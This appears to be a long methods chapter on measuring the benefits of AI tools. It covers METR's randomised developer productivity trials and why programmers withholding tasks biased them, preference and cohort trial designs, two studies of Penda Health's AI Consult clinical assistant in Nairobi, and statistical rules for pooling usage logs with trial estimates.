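METR began the new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories, and a coin toss again decided whether they could use AI for each task. METR now paid them $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

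| Programmers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial: 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial: 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% may reflect better tools, but the ten who came back were also the ones willing to do some of their work without AI for a third of the original pay.

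More programmers than before declined to take part in METR's trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those who took part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% told METR that they held some back to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes on six of them and 60 minutes on the other four, an average saving of 27 minutes. If she submits only the first six to the trial, it will find a saving of 5 minutes, which is correct for those tasks but less than a fifth of the average saving in her ordinary work. No statistical test on the trial's data would reveal the problem.

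METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals and missing tasks, and that the pay cut probably contributed. The pay, the tools and most of the participants changed between the two trials, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to better AI.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks that had entered the trial if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This damages the randomised comparison itself. If people give up on the longest tasks, the finished ones make work without AI look quicker than it is.

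Timing was also unreliable when programmers used AI agents, which can work on a task unattended. The programmer often did something else while waiting and then had to judge how much time the first task had taken. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slow, while estimating only the minutes spent paying attention to the task could produce an error in either direction. Some programmers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so the times may be for code of different quality.

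### Is the result a lower bound?

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on AI's true benefit to these programmers. The missing tasks and people are probably those that AI would help most, and the unfinished tasks probably lower the estimate too.

An outside reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, gives this some support. AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where programmers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Losing tasks with large expected savings would therefore lower the average. To favour a large speed-up, TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and programmers were missing and that their gains were near the top of those observed. This raised the estimate to about 20%. The true effect could be larger still, because AI could have saved more time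 on the missing tasks than on any in the sample.

Whether the estimate is a lower bound also depends on the baseline. *Cyborg evals* argues that programmers who have grown used to AI are now slower without it than programmers were before AI existed. If so, a trial today could overstate the speed-up since before AI, while correctly measuring how much speed programmers would lose by giving it up now.

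Time saved can also exceed the value gained. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. The dashboard was not very important, so without AI the researcher might never have built it, and counting the full time saved would exaggerate the benefit. If a trial lets people choose their tasks, its designers therefore have to specify whether they mean the tasks people would do without AI or the tasks they do now that they have it. METR suspects that the tasks in its two trials lay between the two.

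### What METR has tried since

METR listed six alternatives in February 2026.

| Alternative | What it would improve | What would remain a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | More people would accept working without AI | Short trials miss long projects and learning |
| Observational data, such as records of AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | Confounding |
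| Questionnaires | They are cheap and can reach many people | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| Fixed tasks set by the researchers | Nobody can hold tasks back | The tasks may differ from participants' own work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | They need no participants working without AI | They do not measure the effect on a person's work |
| Randomising each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing | Task selection matters less | More programmers would refuse, and the estimate would be less precise |

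METR has since reported results from some of these. For the questionnaire, it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. METR doubts the size of these figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It also examined seven respondents who had given at least two answers of ten times or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

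The most recent result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. In this pilot, METR randomised participants to one of two AI models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tuned (further trained) an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

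Participants in the pilot could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But like any comparison of two AI systems, the pilot does not estimate what either one adds to unaided work, and it covers only one task, which METR chose.

### Following the people who refuse

Medical researchers have long dealt with patients who refuse randomisation because they want a particular treatment. In a comprehensive cohort design, those patients get the treatment they want and the researchers follow them alongside the randomised patients. *Understanding controlled trials* describes the four groups in a comparison of treatments A and B: people randomised to A, people randomised to B, people who chose A and people who chose B.

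METR could have used this design with the programmers who declined to join its trial, recording their tasks and times while they kept using AI. It would then have known how many people refused, what work they did and how experienced they were, and could have checked whether they resembled the people in the trial.

Data from the cohort that refuses randomisation do not show how much AI helps its members. Suppose programmers in this cohort take 70 minutes per task with AI, and those whom the trial assigns to AI take 85. Both groups have AI, so access to it cannot explain the 15-minute gap. The refusers may be faster programmers, have easier tasks or get more out of AI, and the data fit all three explanations. *Understanding controlled trials* calls the analysis of such designs "uncertain". It is safest to leave the cohort out of the estimated treatment effect, since including it would bring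 back the confounding found in usage logs.

The cohort can also draw people away from the trial. Some patients who have a preference would still accept randomisation, but they may decline it if the researchers offer them their choice.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a study with a similar structure, including a baseline survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and randomly chose 400 of them to receive two months of Claude Code, its own product. It then followed them and a control group for six months, along with about 250 researchers who already used such agents. Recruiting people before they depend on AI makes them much less likely to refuse to go without it.

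Existing users produced more research than non-users, and an automated grader rated its quality higher. In the randomised comparison, people given Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The results may differ because existing users were already more productive researchers, because they gain more from the tool than newcomers do, or because six months is too short for a new project to become a paper.

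The control group was free to use AI, and 35% of its members used it for analysis, compared with 42% of those given Claude Code. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed also rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. Even if a trial starts before people adopt a system, the difference in use between its groups can therefore shrink within months.

### Randomising people to choose or to be assigned

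A different design can measure how the effect varies with people's preferences. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial that first randomises people to an assigned group or a choice group. It then randomises each person in the assigned group to a treatment and lets those in the choice group pick their own.

Suppose a trial of an AI coding assistant produces these invented results.

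| Group | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|
| Assigned to AI | 85 |
| Assigned to no AI | 100 |
| Chose AI (60% of the choice group) | 70 |
| Chose no AI (40% of the choice group) | 80 |

A usage log with task times would give only the last two rows, and comparing them suggests that AI saves 10 minutes (70 − 80 = −10). The assigned groups show that it saves 15 minutes on average (85 − 100 = −15).

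The trial never observes how people who prefer AI would do without it, or how the others would do with it. But chance decided who could choose, so about 60% of the people in each assigned group would also have picked AI. The average for everyone assigned to AI is therefore a mixture of the two kinds of people. If x is the time that people who prefer no AI would take with it, then

85 = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × x, so x = (85 − 42) ÷ 0.4 = 107.5.

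Similarly, if y is the time that people who prefer AI would take without it, then

100 = 0.6 × y + 0.4 × 80, so y = (100 − 32) ÷ 0.6 = 113.3.

| | With AI | Without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer AI (60%) | 70 | 113.3 | −43.3 |
| People who prefer no AI (40%) | 107.5 | 80 | +27.5 |
| Everyone | 85 | 100 | −15 |

The two effects average to the −15 found in the assigned groups, since 0.6 × (−43.3) + 0.4 × 27.5 = −15. AI greatly speeds up the people who prefer it and slows down the others. The log-style comparison doesn't show this because, without AI, the people who prefer it take 113.3 − 80 = 33.3 minutes longer than the others. Adding that gap to the effect of AI on them gives the log-style result, −43.3 + 33.3 = −10.

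The choice group as a whole averages 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74 minutes. This is 26 minutes less than the group assigned to no AI and 11 less than the group assigned to AI, so a company with these results should let its programmers choose whether to use AI. Both differences are randomised comparisons, because the programmers were randomly assigned to the three groups.

### What the calculation assumes

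Splitting the effect by preference also requires assuming that choosing a treatment does not itself change the outcome. People who pick AI must take as long with it as they would if someone had assigned it to them, and the same must be true of people who pick no AI.

Suppose instead that people who choose AI work harder to justify their choice, so they take 70 minutes when they choose it but would take 75 if assigned to it. Then x would be (85 − 45) ÷ 0.4 = 100. The effect of assigning AI would be 75 − 113.3 = −38.3 minutes for those who prefer it and 100 − 80 = +20 minutes for the others. The average would still be −15 minutes, but the original calculation would have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

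Medical evidence suggests that patients' preferences can affect trial results. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* combined eight trials of treatments for muscle and joint problems, with 1,594 patients. Patients assigned to the treatment they preferred did 0.162 standard deviations better than patients with no preference. The difference is small, and the trials did not randomise preferences, so patients with a preference may have differed in other ways.

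Some people have no preference. Walter and colleagues apply their method to a trial of surgery and drugs for heavy menstrual bleeding, where 90 of the 130 women in the choice group had no preference. The researchers randomised those women, and the calculation treats them as a third type of participant with their own average outcomes.

The estimates by preference are also imprecise, because dividing by 0.4 or 0.6 magnifies random error. In the coding example, suppose 400 programmers do one task each, half of them are in the choice group, and task times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The 95% confidence interval would be about ±11 minutes for the average effect, ±16 minutes for the effect on people who prefer AI, and ±25 minutes for the effect on the rest. In an ordinary trial of the same 400 people, the interval for the average effect would be about ±8 minutes. In the bleeding trial,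 only 40 women made a choice, and the estimated differences between preference groups were too imprecise to be useful.

Refusals are the greater danger for AI trials. In the bleeding trial, 41 women in the assigned group refused to take part after entering the study, compared with 5 in the choice group. The calculation depends on both groups containing the same mix of people, and uneven refusal changes the mix in each group.

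In the coding example, suppose a third of the people who prefer AI leave the trial when assigned to no AI. Half of the people remaining in the no-AI group would then prefer AI and half would not, so the group's average time would be (113.3 + 80) ÷ 2 = 96.7 minutes instead of 100. The estimated average effect would shrink from −15 to −11.7, and the estimated effect on people who prefer AI from −43.3 to −37.8.

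### People who refuse every arm without AI

Neither design can measure the effect of AI on people who refuse to work without it, whatever they are assigned. A parallel cohort follows them, but only while they use AI. The choice design requires everyone who joins to accept some chance of being assigned to work without AI, so these people either never join or leave when they get that assignment. Randomly offering access doesn't help either, because they use AI with or without the offer.

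Researchers can at least report how much the missing people might change the result. Suppose 20% of users refuse and the trial finds an effect of −15 minutes per task on the other 80%. If the effect on the refusers is r, the average effect on all users is 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × r. This is −12 minutes if AI does nothing for the refusers and −24 if it saves them an hour per task, and the trial's data cannot narrow that range.

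Higher pay might bring in some of the people who refuse, but it could be expensive. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay. For a future survey, it suggests actually taking away people's AI access for a month with some probability. If researchers paid each person the sum they had asked for and also measured their work, people would lose access at random, even among those who would have refused a trial at $50 an hour. Such trials are likely to become more expensive as AI improves, because participants will have more extra work to do without it.

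## One clinical assistant studied twice in the same clinics

An employer can avoid many refusals by deciding which staff get an AI tool first. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, did this in an early 2025 study of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes. Four days after the study ended, a research team began a second trial of the tool in the same clinics. The first study reported fewer clinical errors, but the second found no significant benefit to patients.

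### How AI Consult works

Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and treats patients without a doctor. Whenever the officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model flagged no problems, and a yellow bell means there is advice to read. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before going on. The officer can ignore any of the advice.

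In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

An earlier version of the assistant worked only when the officer pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months of 2024. Officers used it mainly for difficult cases, so comparing the visits where they used it with the rest would probably have made the tool look worse than it was. The version in both 2025 studies checks every visit automatically.

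### The first study: errors in clinicians' notes

In the first study, Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive AI Consult, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda and OpenAI call it a quality improvement study, so it is easy to mistake for an observational one. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, but the main results cover the period from 1 March because Penda used the first month to train clinicians and fix the software.

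The study included 106 clinicians in 15 clinics and reported a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI, which funded the study and took part in the analysis, selected 108 physicians to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Calculated from the published figures, the diagnostic error rate was about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and the treatment error rate was about 49% with it and 57% without it.

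The physicians often disagreed. When two of them rated the same notes, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not know who had the tool, so their disagreement is more likely to have hidden a difference than to have created one.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 61% did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

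### The second study: what happened to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of AI Consult. The researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51, and each patient belonged to the group of the officer who saw them. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025.

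The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

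Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with AI Consult. When failures are this rare, a ratio of 0.77 means about 23% fewer failures.

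The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times as high for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. All three differences were statistically significant.

### Why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the adjusted result favours AI Consult, most likely because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 with it and 585 without.

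In the first study, Penda divided the clinicians within each clinic. The trial's researchers randomised officers in blocks of four, six or eight, but do not say they did this separately for each clinic. Each clinic had only about six officers, so chance could easily have put most of a clinic's officers in the same group.

The table below divides the clinics into the eight with more AI Consult patients and the eight with more control patients. The patient numbers and the overall totals are real, but the numbers of failures in each set of clinics are invented.

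| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Eight clinics with more AI Consult patients | 88 of 3,291 (2.7%) | 52 of 1,511 (3.4%) |
| Eight clinics with more control patients | 14 of 1,402 (1.0%) | 42 of 3,143 (1.3%) |
| All clinics | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |

In this example, AI Consult cuts failures by about a quarter in both sets of clinics. The overall failure rate is still higher with AI Consult than without it, because 70% of the AI Consult patients attended the clinics where failures were common, compared with 32% of the control patients.

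For this to explain the whole reversal, failures would have to be about two and a half times as common in the first eight clinics, which is a large difference for clinics run by one company. Differences between officers may explain some of the reversal, because a few busy officers with many failures can raise a group's raw percentage. The statistical model also adjusts for this.

The adjusted result is the better estimate because AI Consult cannot have changed which clinic a patient attended. But it is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients.

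News reports can make the trial sound better or worse depending on which figure they use. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the AI Consult group had more failures in the raw count. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw figures, 2.2% and 2.0%, without the adjusted result.

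### Fewer errors and no proven benefit

The two studies largely agree once we compare similar outcomes.

| Outcome | First study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, rated from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment, rated from notes | 13% fewer errors | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high |
| Patients' health | Odds ratio for not feeling better about 0.88 (roughly 0.7 to 1.1) | Odds ratio for treatment failure 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

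In the first study, physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors with AI Consult, but in the trial, researchers detected no benefit to patients two weeks later. These findings can both be true because most of the errors that physicians find in notes do no visible harm in that time. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the first study's visits without AI Consult, whereas treatment failed for only 2% of the trial's control patients. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the clinician does.

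If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, by 13%, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.74%, or about 2.6 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. This reduction is well within the trial's confidence interval.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. With the same assumptions about clustering, a trial would need about 130,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 13% fall. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

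AI Consult may also have improved the notes more than the care. It prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the first study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A physician who sees only the notes may score a well-documented visit higher even if the patient got the same treatment. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, the measured fall in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when physicians rated them. They suggest this could be because a language model had also checked the notes during the visit.

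*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility more directly in two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. Across 450 patients, the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans. The feedback reduced this by only 0.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

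Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 of the patients, using the written records. They found that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined those 59 patients found a reduction of 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

This supports the concern about rating notes, but it does not show whether the concern applies to Penda. Abaluck and colleagues chose the 59 patients because the physicians had found serious problems or a large difference between the two plans. Much of the disagreement involved patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors may have judged the long-term risks better. The tool and the health workers' training also differed from those at Penda.

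The Kenyan trial provides some evidence about care that doesn't depend on overall ratings of the notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in whether patients with a fever received antibiotics correctly, though that comparison included only 315 patients. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI Consult, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. The tool therefore probably changed some prescriptions, but it isn't clear that this made patients healthier.

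In their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues say their results are consistent with the first study, and that better documentation in that study "mediated" the fall in errors. The first study can't show this, because its physicians judged both the documentation and the decisions from the same notes. Better notes may have led to better decisions or only made them look better.

### Whether the two studies could be combined

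Both studies assigned the tool at random, so combining them would not add observational data to a trial. Random assignment alone doesn't make two studies compatible, though.

| | First study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patient outcome | How patients felt after 8 days, with 61% missing | Treatment failure within 14 days, with about 1% lost to follow-up |
| Period | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
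| Tool | Version 2 with GPT-4o, plus coaching from March | Version 2 with GPT-4o, with no added incentives to use it |
| Assignment | Half of the clinicians in each clinic, at random | Officers across all clinics, at random |
| Population | In-person visits by patients who had signed Penda's general consent form | Patients with acute problems who agreed to join and take follow-up calls |

**Outcome.** A patient who still has a cough after eight days but stays at home counts as "not feeling better" in the first study but not as a treatment failure in the trial. The most comparable outcome is probably unplanned return visits to Penda, which followed 6.0% of visits with AI Consult and 6.2% without it in the first study. The narrow confidence intervals imply that these figures cover all visits in the main period, including those of patients who never answered the phone. Analysts could count return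 visits in the trial too. To compare the ratings, one panel could score a mixed sample of notes from both studies on a single scale.

The two studies did not overlap in time, so the mix of illnesses may have changed between them. This matters less if analysts estimate the effect within each study and then average the two effects, as with the energy supplier's winter and spring results. It matters a great deal if they merge the groups. The first study has about 4,300 control patients with a known outcome in its main period, of whom 4.3% were not feeling better. Adding them to the trial's controls would raise the share of control patients not feeling better from 2.0% to about 3.1%, and the AI Consult group's 2.2% would then look like a large benefit.

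Agweyu and colleagues call the tool in the first study "almost identical" to theirs. They list the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but their trial began in April, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise. The button-operated version is a different treatment. Clinicians made no changes in response to its advice in 62% of the visits reviewed in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

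The two studies differed more in the support given with the tool than in the software. From March, Penda coached the first study's AI Consult group, appointed a champion in each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues at resolving red alerts. The first study therefore measured the effect of AI Consult plus coaching. Treatment errors fell by 4% (−3% to 11%) in the month before coaching began and by 13% afterwards. Coaching may explain the larger fall, but Penda also made the software faster, and clinicians had more practice.

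Both studies randomised clinicians, and many clinicians were probably in both. Penda employs just over 100 clinical officers, and the trial began four days after the first study ended. If the trial's researchers randomised officers without regard to their earlier groups, about half of the control officers who had been in the first study would have just lost access to the tool.

The control officers' previous use of the tool could bias the trial in either direction, as in the EDITH screening trial, depending on whether they had learned from the tool or come to rely on it. In the first study, the share of visits whose first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool but did not fall among the others, so those with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues give other reasons why the effect might look small, including sharing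 between colleagues and Penda's already high standards, but do not mention the control officers' previous use. The overlap also means that the two estimates are not independent, so a simple average would look more precise than it is.

**Population.** The trial left out people who came for planned wellness visits, needed emergency care, could not consent or could not take follow-up calls. Although Penda's clinics are open day and night, only 4% of the trial's patients came at night and 6% on a weekend. The first study included the 78% of eligible visits in which the patient had signed the general consent form.

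It is safer to report the two odds ratios for patients' health side by side than to average them. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result and assumes the same clustering in both studies is 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.03, but nearly two thirds of the weight goes to the study in which 61% of the outcomes are missing. The ratings are better suited to combining once a single panel has scored both sets of notes, though the result would still be a rating of notes rather than a measure of patients' health.

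### What a broader randomised study would have added

The trial's researchers screened 17,626 patients and found 6,713 of them (38%) ineligible. They excluded another 570 because the clinical officers who saw them had not consented to take part. These officers may have disliked AI Consult or may have been new or temporary staff, and its effect on their patients could differ from the effect measured in the trial.

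A FACTIVE-style protocol would have kept the trial as its core and added a randomised part for the broader population. Much of that part already existed. The officers in the trial kept the same assignment throughout, so randomisation also determined whether AI Consult was available for many of the ineligible patients they saw. The researchers lacked only those patients' outcomes. For patients who had signed the general consent form, Penda's records could have supplied some of these, such as return visits and prescriptions.

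At the first study's rate, about 57,000 comparable visits took place during the trial, of which about 44,000 would have had general consent. Using them would have added less precision than it seems, because there were still only about 100 officers. Under the clustering assumed in the trial's plan, 44,000 visits provide as much information as about 13,000 independent ones, roughly twice as much as the trial had. The greater gain would have been covering nights, weekends and patients who can't be reached by phone.

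Including the 570 patients would have required their officers to accept random assignment. Penda could have made the rollout a management decision, as it did in the first study, if an ethics committee had agreed.

The trial's conditions were already close to everyday use for the officers, who could ignore the advice and got no extra encouragement to follow it. Neither study randomised the coaching. PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced the trial in March 2025, while the first study was still running, so a single protocol might have been able to cover both. It could have randomly assigned officers to AI Consult or no AI, and also to coaching or no coaching, with coached officers without AI receiving coaching on their notes instead of on the tool.

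Such a study could not have shown whether coaching prevents treatment failures, because they are too rare. It might have shown whether coaching reduces errors in notes, but only with many more ratings. With as many rated notes as the first study, the confidence interval for the difference between coached and uncoached officers would extend about 12 percentage points on either side of the estimate. That margin is larger than the 8-point difference between the first study's two periods in how much treatment errors fell.

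## Rules for pooling observational data with a randomised estimate

Penda's two studies would be awkward to average, but both assigned AI Consult at random. Pooling a trial with a usage log is riskier because it can introduce confounding into the trial's estimate. It is tempting because a log may hold a thousand times as many records, which makes the standard error much smaller. Statisticians developed most of these pooling methods for drug trials where recruiting enough patients is difficult, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI system.

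### Exchangeability

Pooling is valid if outside and trial participants with the same measured characteristics would have the same average outcomes under the same treatment. This is exchangeability, the condition that randomisation creates between the groups of a trial, applied to two sources of data. For people without the system, it means

E[Y(0) | X, in the trial] = E[Y(0) | X, outside the trial and not using the system],

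where Y(0) is the outcome without the system and X stands for the measured characteristics. If the outside data include users too, the matching condition has to hold for Y(1), the outcome with the system.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways the condition can fail. In covariate shift, the two sources differ in a variable recorded in both, such as the advisers' experience, and an analyst can adjust for it. In outcome drift, people with identical records still have different outcomes.

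*Robust Estimation and Inference with Selective Borrowing in Hybrid Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a lung cancer example of how drift can arise. The trial recorded how well patients could manage daily activities, but the cancer registry did not, so no adjustment could remove a difference in fitness between the two groups. Being in a trial can also change what people do. *Adaptive-TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect based on Randomized Controlled Trial Augmented* (van der Laan, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) notes that trial participants may follow their treatment more closely than other patients.

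A concurrent randomised control group makes exchangeability partly testable. Suppose control advisers in the energy supplier's trial resolve 70% of enquiries, while outside advisers with the same experience and workload, also working without the assistant, resolve 66% over the same months. Either exchangeability fails or the gap is due to chance. If the two rates matched, exchangeability would be more credible, but only for advisers without the assistant. Outside advisers who use the assistant must be compared separately with the trial's assistant group.

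This check requires a randomised control group. Yang and colleagues describe a reanalysis of SORAML, a leukaemia trial, in which researchers replaced the placebo group with artificial patients from a generative AI model. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events such as relapse and death occurred, was 0.66 with the artificial patients and 0.64 with the real placebo group. The researchers could tell that the two results were close only because they had the real placebo group.

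Outside controls are a particular problem for AI systems because, once an AI assistant is on general release, many of the people without it have decided against it. A drug trial can borrow controls from a time when nobody could get the new drug, so those patients never turned it down. Records from before an AI system's release also avoid this problem, but they cover a different period from the trial. The best outside controls are probably people who cannot get the system yet for reasons unrelated to their work, such as staff at sites with a later installation date.

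### How much bias pooling can tolerate

Suppose a trial gives an unbiased estimate with standard error s_r, and a log gives an estimate with standard error s_o and bias b. The usual way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared standard error. The log's weight is then

w = s_r² ÷ (s_r² + s_o²).

An estimate's mean squared error is its average squared distance from the true effect, which equals its squared standard error plus its squared bias. If the random errors in the two sources are independent (which requires removing trial participants from the log), the mean squared errors are

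trial alone: s_r²

pooled: s_r²s_o² ÷ (s_r² + s_o²) + w²b².

The pooled figure is smaller only if w²b² < s_r⁴ ÷ (s_r² + s_o²). Dividing both sides by w² gives

b² < s_r² + s_o².

Suppose the assistant raises the resolution rate by an estimated 4 points in the supplier's trial (standard error 2) and 9 points in its log (standard error 0.3). The log gets 4 ÷ 4.09 = 98% of the weight, so the pooled estimate, 8.9, is almost the same as the log's. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.3 to 9.5, compared with 0.1 to 7.9 for the trial alone. Pooling improves the estimate only if the log's bias is below √4.09, or about 2 points.

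The weights depend only on the standard errors, so a larger log gets more weight however biased it is.

The supplier could first test whether the trial and the log agree. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √(s_r² + s_o²). The break-even bias, at which pooling stops helping, equals this standard error whatever the size of the trial or the log. A test with the usual 5% false positive rate detects a bias of that size only about 17% of the time.

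In the example, the gap of 5 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so the test would detect it. If the estimate from the log had been 7.5 points, the test would not have detected a significant conflict, and the pooled estimate would have been 7.4.

More log data would not improve the test much, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the trial. To detect a bias of 2 points 80% of the time, the supplier would need a trial nine or ten times as large, and a trial that large would measure the assistant's effect well enough without the log.

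### Checks before pooling

One check that doesn't depend on the trial's small sample is to compare outcomes from before the assistant arrived. If the advisers who now use it already resolved more enquiries than their colleagues in the year before, the log is confounded. This was the case at NAV IT, where future Copilot users were already writing more code.

Another is to look at an outcome the system cannot affect, which statisticians call a negative control. Suppose the assistant doesn't work on enquiries that arrive by letter. If its users also resolve more of these enquiries than non-users do, something other than the assistant must explain the difference and probably affects the other enquiries too.

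These checks can use the whole log. At a standard error of 0.3, the supplier would detect a 1-point difference in the resolution of letters about 90% of the time, whereas comparing the log with the trial would detect a 1-point bias only 8% of the time.

Passing these checks doesn't prove exchangeability. If an adviser started using the assistant this spring after moving to an easier queue, comparing last year's outcomes would not reveal the resulting bias. Comparing the letters would reveal it only if the move also affected them. A failed check is still a good reason not to pool.

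Yang and colleagues would also reject outside data if important confounders or outcomes are missing or unvalidated, or if the outcome influences what gets recorded. A log of thumbs-up ratings has this last problem because people are more likely to rate an answer that delighted or annoyed them.

### Test-then-pool

In the simplest formal method, the analyst tests whether the observational data agree with the trial. If the difference is not significant, the analyst pools all the data at full weight; otherwise, the analyst uses the trial alone. The method requires only the two sets of results and a significance level for the test.

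The table applies it to the supplier's standard errors of 2 and 0.3. The typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, is 2.0 points for the trial alone. The false positive rates are for an assistant that has no effect.

| Log's bias, in points | Typical error after pooling | Chance that the test finds a conflict | False positive rate if the supplier always pools | False positive rate with test-then-pool |
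|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8% | 91% | 87% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 17% | nearly 100% | 86% |
| 4 | 3.9 | 51% | nearly 100% | 52% |
| 6 | 5.9 | 84% | nearly 100% | 18% |

With a bias of 1 point, pooling halves the typical error. The pooled estimate is close to the truth, but its confidence interval is so narrow that it excludes zero nine times in ten even when the system has no effect. Pooling could therefore badly mislead someone who wants to know whether the system works at all, even if it is sensible for someone who wants a best guess.

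The test helps most when the bias is large. Even with no bias, test-then-pool has a false positive rate of 9%, because either the pooled estimate or the trial result alone can be significant by chance. When the trial result is extreme enough to be significant on its own, the test usually detects a conflict with the observational data, so the analyst uses the trial result alone.

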